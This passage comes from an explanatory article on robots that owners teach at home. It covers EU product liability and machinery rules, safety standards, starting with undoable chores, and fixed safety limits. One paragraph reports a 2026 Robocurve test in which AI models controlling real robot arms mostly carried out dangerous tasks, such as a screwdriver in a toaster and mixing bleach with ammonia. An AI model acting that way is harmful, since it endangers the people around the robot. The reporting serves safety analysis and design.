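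Liability also depends on who was hurt. If the soup burns the owner, a court may reduce the compensation because of the owner's fault. If it burns a guest, the owner is a third party, so the maker cannot use the owner's poor teaching to reduce what it owes. The guest may also be able to sue the owner under national law.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. This applies only to commercial activity, so an owner who teaches a robot at home would not become its manufacturer, but a firm that retrained robots and sold them to care homes might.

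The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the person shows that it is likely, and the maker can then try to disprove it. No contract can take these rights away. But a maker can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

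EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than first set, according to the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. 1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027, so European buyers would have the new protection. Its first customers are American, and US product liability is mostly state law, so their protection may depend on where they live.

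The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which as adopted applies from January 2027, deals with risks before a machine is sold. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, explains that an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. For a home robot that counts as machinery, this would cover a learned system that stops the arm when a person comes close, but not an owner's lesson about bowls. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the trade body CEMA, says that the maker must also consider how a self-evolving machine will behave after sale, especially where it will move and what tasks it will do, and that the machine must store data on its safety software's decisions. Makers therefore have a reason to keep safety functions fixed and let owners teach only the rest.

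International standards are less settled. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014. Its replacement, which sets conditions for physical contact between robots and people, is a final draft in the approval phase, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. Another standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that have to balance. Cutting the power stops an ordinary robot arm safely, but a humanoid without power can fall on somebody. Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association, expects this standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Standards are voluntary, but Franklin points out that customers and regulators can make companies follow them by demanding certification.

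### Starting with mistakes the owner can undo

An owner cannot wait eight years for proof that a robot is reliable, but can start it on jobs where mistakes do little harm. A robot that clears plastic cups while someone watches can complete its 14 clean runs in two weeks, and a mistake means only putting a cup back. The owner can then leave it alone with cups and start watching it with glasses. Success with cups does not prove that the robot is reliable with glasses, so each kind of job needs its own count of clean runs.

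Whether the owner can undo a mistake depends on the household as well as the job. If a robot moves a phone from the sofa to the kitchen, the owner can easily move it back, unless the owner is an older person who has just fallen and needs to call for help. A robot's maker can list the chores that are safe for it to learn early, but somebody who knows the household has to check the list.

A preview before the robot acts takes about as much attention as a question and can prevent both slips and misunderstandings. Suppose watching a preview takes 1 unit of effort and the owner catches half of the mistakes it shows. Watching is then worthwhile when half of (1 − p) × C is more than 1, where p is the robot's reliability and C is the harm a mistake does, measured in the same units. If a broken glass counts as 50, the owner should watch whenever the robot is less than 96 percent reliable. Half may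 be optimistic, though, because people often misread previews, as they did in the mug experiment.

Asking the owner directly does not make medicines safe for the robot to handle. If a wrong pill is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, and a tired owner names the wrong one once in 200 times, the average harm per answer is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 times that of the interruption. Better inference or more questions would not remove this risk, so for mistakes this harmful the robot needs limits that no lesson can change. For example, it might be barred from handling medicines or knives, pressing harder than a set force, or carrying hot liquid near a person.

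A maker cannot rely on a general AI model to enforce such limits. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that in September 2026 the company Robocurve asked three models to do dangerous jobs with real robot arms, including putting a screwdriver in a toaster and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll, but GPT-6 Astra refused none. On the other four jobs, the two models went ahead in 158 of 160 trials. Across all five jobs, Astra succeeded in 60 of its 97 attempts and Claude in 34 of 80.

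Robocurve gave the models plain instructions, but a naive user could accidentally lead a robot into the same danger, for example by sweeping a metal spoon into the toaster along with the crumbs while demonstrating how to tidy a worktop. A limit in separate software, or in the strength of the motors, would work whatever the demonstration contained. It would also work when the robot failed to recognise what was in front of it, which seems to be why the simulated toddler was given a knife.

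Limits like these also rule out help that some owners badly want. Someone with weak hands may have bought the robot to lift pans of boiling water, but no amount of careful teaching would override the limit. The maker could relax it after testing that skill thousands of times on its own robots, which an owner cannot do at home.
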